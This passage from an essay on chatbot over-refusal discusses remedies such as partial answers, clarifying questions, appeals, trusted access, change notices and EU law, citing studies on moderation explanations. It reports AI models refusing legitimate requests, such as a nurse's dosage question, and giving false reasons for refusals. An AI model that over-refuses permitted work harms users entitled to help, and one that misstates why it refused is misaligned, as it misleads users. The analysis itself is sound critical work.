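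People with plainly harmless questions therefore gained the least, although the grader tended to be strict and labeled some arguably legitimate requests malicious. People whose legitimate requests look suspicious may gain much more. On 2,000 prompts, human reviewers found the new version more helpful 53% of the time and the old one 30%, and the rest were ties. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe and 87% of the old one's.

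In the model of the decision to ask, the user loses less from a partial answer than from a refusal. Suppose a partial answer gives the fearful user 0.3 of the value of a full answer and halves her distress, reducing *c* from 2 to 1. She would then keep asking if she thought the chance of an incomplete answer was below 53%, up from 30%. These values are invented, and Yuan and colleagues did not examine whether users asked more questions afterwards.

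Partial answers also can't help if a separate filter blocks the request first, as happened in most of the GPT-5.5 refusals that Wintermute and colleagues recorded on routine biology tasks.

Another drawback is that users may not realize something is missing. *Let Them Down Easy!* used partial answers that were deliberately vague and never mentioned a refusal, which the researchers said created an "illusion of compliance". A nurse who received a general answer about paracetamol might not be discouraged from asking again, but she might also think no more precise guidance existed.

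A model can give a partial answer and be open about what it left out. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 said it would not give detailed instructions, then suggested relevant safety standards and manufacturers' data. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. A useful answer to the nurse would state that it had left out the dose and direct her to a poisons service or the hospital pharmacist. She might still feel some of the discomfort of a refusal, but she would know to look elsewhere.

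### Questions, appeals and trusted access

A chatbot could also ask about the user's purpose before deciding how to respond. If the nurse's question is ambiguous, the chatbot might ask whether she is checking a prescription or dealing with a suspected overdose. Her reply could correct a misunderstanding and lead to a better answer. *Let Them Down Easy!* did not include clarifying questions among its five response styles, so its ratings don't show how users would react to them.

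People with harmful aims can lie, which is one reason to judge the answer's safety rather than the stated purpose. Clarifying questions may also feel like an interrogation, and someone who fears leaving a record may not want to explain why they are asking. Such questions probably work best when the extra detail would improve the answer anyway.

Appeals matter most when a user has lost an account or fears losing it. Gao and colleagues analyzed the policies of 14 tools and found that few described a way to challenge an individual refusal. If a single question is refused, most people would find it quicker to try a search engine, so a slow appeal would do little for them. A quick second check would be more useful, especially if the service told the user when it had made a mistake.

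Successful appeals could also help a company improve its filter, although, like usage records, they would leave out the most discouraged users.

Legitimate professional work can also look like misuse, a problem that trusted access addresses. OpenAI has such a program for cybersecurity and Anthropic has one for life scientists. Verification outside the conversation is more reliable than a claim in a prompt, which a model may treat as a trick. A biologist with approved access could work with fewer interruptions while the public filter stayed strict.

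Trusted-access programs can leave out students, independent researchers and people with private health questions. They also require users to identify themselves, which may deter people worried about surveillance. A company might also worry less about false positives in its public service once its most influential professional users have separate access. Trusted access is therefore a poor substitute for an accurate public filter, though it works well for some specialists.

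### Visible fallbacks and notices of change

After Anthropic abandoned Fable 5's invisible safeguard for AI development, it promised to notify users of every flagged request, saying, "You will see this every time it happens" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

A visible fallback makes it easier for users to tell an intervention from an ordinary bad answer. But it doesn't show whether the filter was right or reach anyone who has stopped using the service. Announcing that a rule has changed is the most direct remedy for those people.

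In the model, a fearful user who stopped after one refusal puts the chance of another at 33%. If she trusts a notice as much as one successful answer, her estimate falls to 29%, just low enough for her to ask again. A user who had two refusals in a row would have to trust the notice as much as four successful answers. A vague announcement about "improved safeguards" might persuade the user with one refusal, but probably not the user with two. An example of a question the system now answers could be more convincing.

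A message inside the app would reach people who missed Anthropic's announcement of the August change to the biology filter but still used Fable 5 for other subjects. It should not be a message such as "You can now ask about overdoses again", which would remind the user that the company had kept a record. A general notice about health questions would be less intrusive.

### What European law requires

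Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users a "clear and specific" statement of reasons for certain restrictions, such as removing or demoting a user's post or suspending their account because the content was illegal or broke the service's terms. The statement must identify the rule and the relevant facts, disclose any use of automation, and explain how to challenge the decision.

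This duty does not clearly cover a chatbot's refusal. The law defines a hosting service as one that stores information provided by users at their request. A chatbot that saves conversations might qualify for that part of its service, but refusing to answer a question doesn't remove it. If the company suspended a user's account over something they wrote, the user would have a stronger claim to an explanation.

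The law doesn't automatically treat search engines as hosting services, so ChatGPT's designation as a very large online search engine does not settle whether it is one. The designation does require OpenAI to assess risks to freedom of expression and information, among other duties. That could lead OpenAI to examine over-refusal across the service, but it would not give the nurse a right to an explanation of each refusal.

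Article 14 requires services to describe their content restrictions in clear language and tell users about significant changes to their terms. If a company retrained a classifier without changing its written terms, it might not have to notify anyone. The law's internal complaint system applies to online platforms, which distribute users' content to the public. Private chats aren't distributed this way, so the complaint system probably offers little help with ordinary refusals.

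### Objections to explaining more

Specific reasons for a moderation decision can help people get around a safeguard. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha acknowledge that explanations on social media may give users clues about how to avoid moderation.

But an AI company can name the subject without revealing which phrase triggered the filter or where the classifier's threshold lies. The nurse only needs to know that the filter covers dangerous doses and not emergency treatment. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, a company may be able to safely disclose only a broad category. Secrecy also gives limited protection if slightly reworded requests already get through, as they did with o3.

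A model's explanations may be false, as GPT-4.1's complaint about an article's length seemed to be. If a separate classifier blocks a request, the service should display the category the classifier recorded instead of asking the language model to guess the reason. When the model itself refuses, the service may have no equally reliable reason to give and should not present the model's account as certain.

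Standard messages may be too general to help. Ma and Kou (2023) interviewed 28 YouTubers about moderation for *Defaulting to boilerplate answers, they didn't engage in a genuine conversation*, and the title reflects the YouTubers' frustration with generic replies. A chatbot could give a fixed, accurate category and link to examples of what it allows.

Frequent notices may deter people. Nahar and colleagues found that giving reasons improved satisfaction less when refusals were common. Repeated messages about flagged activity could also make users feel watched. Companies can limit this by sending notices only when the service changes or withholds an answer, and by stating whether the event affects the user's account. If refusals are so frequent that even brief notices become a burden, companies should fix the filter first.

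### Satisfaction and return

Clearer rules and better explanations may make people happier without leading them to ask again. In Jhaver and colleagues' survey, Reddit users who had received explanations were more likely to consider a removal fair and say they would post again. In the larger study of Reddit activity, users who received explanations posted less. The two studies covered different people, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the contrast is a reason to distrust what users say they will do.

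Users can also become more satisfied because a service has become less safe. Participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* preferred full answers even when told to imagine a malicious motive.

Some evidence suggests that visible rules can encourage people who would otherwise stay silent. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* describes an experiment by Matias that added reminders of the rules to randomly chosen discussions in a Reddit science community. Discussions with reminders were 70% more likely to attract comments from newcomers. The paper suggests that newcomers felt more confident that they could follow the community's norms and would not face abuse. Chatbot users don't risk abuse from other commenters, so the effect on them could be much smaller.

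Seeing moderators explain removals to other people may also help. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha matched Reddit users who had commented in discussions containing a removal explanation with similar users who had not. Those who had probably seen an explanation posted more over the next six months, with no significant change in how often moderators removed their posts. The researchers couldn't confirm who had read the explanations, and people who joined those discussions may already have been growing more active.

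Chatbot users rarely see when a chatbot refuses other people's questions. A company could publish examples of legitimate questions that its filter wrongly blocked, along with the answers it now gives. A hospital could similarly share questions that its chatbot has answered for staff. A nurse who had stopped asking about overdoses might then see that the chatbot had answered a colleague's question about naloxone.
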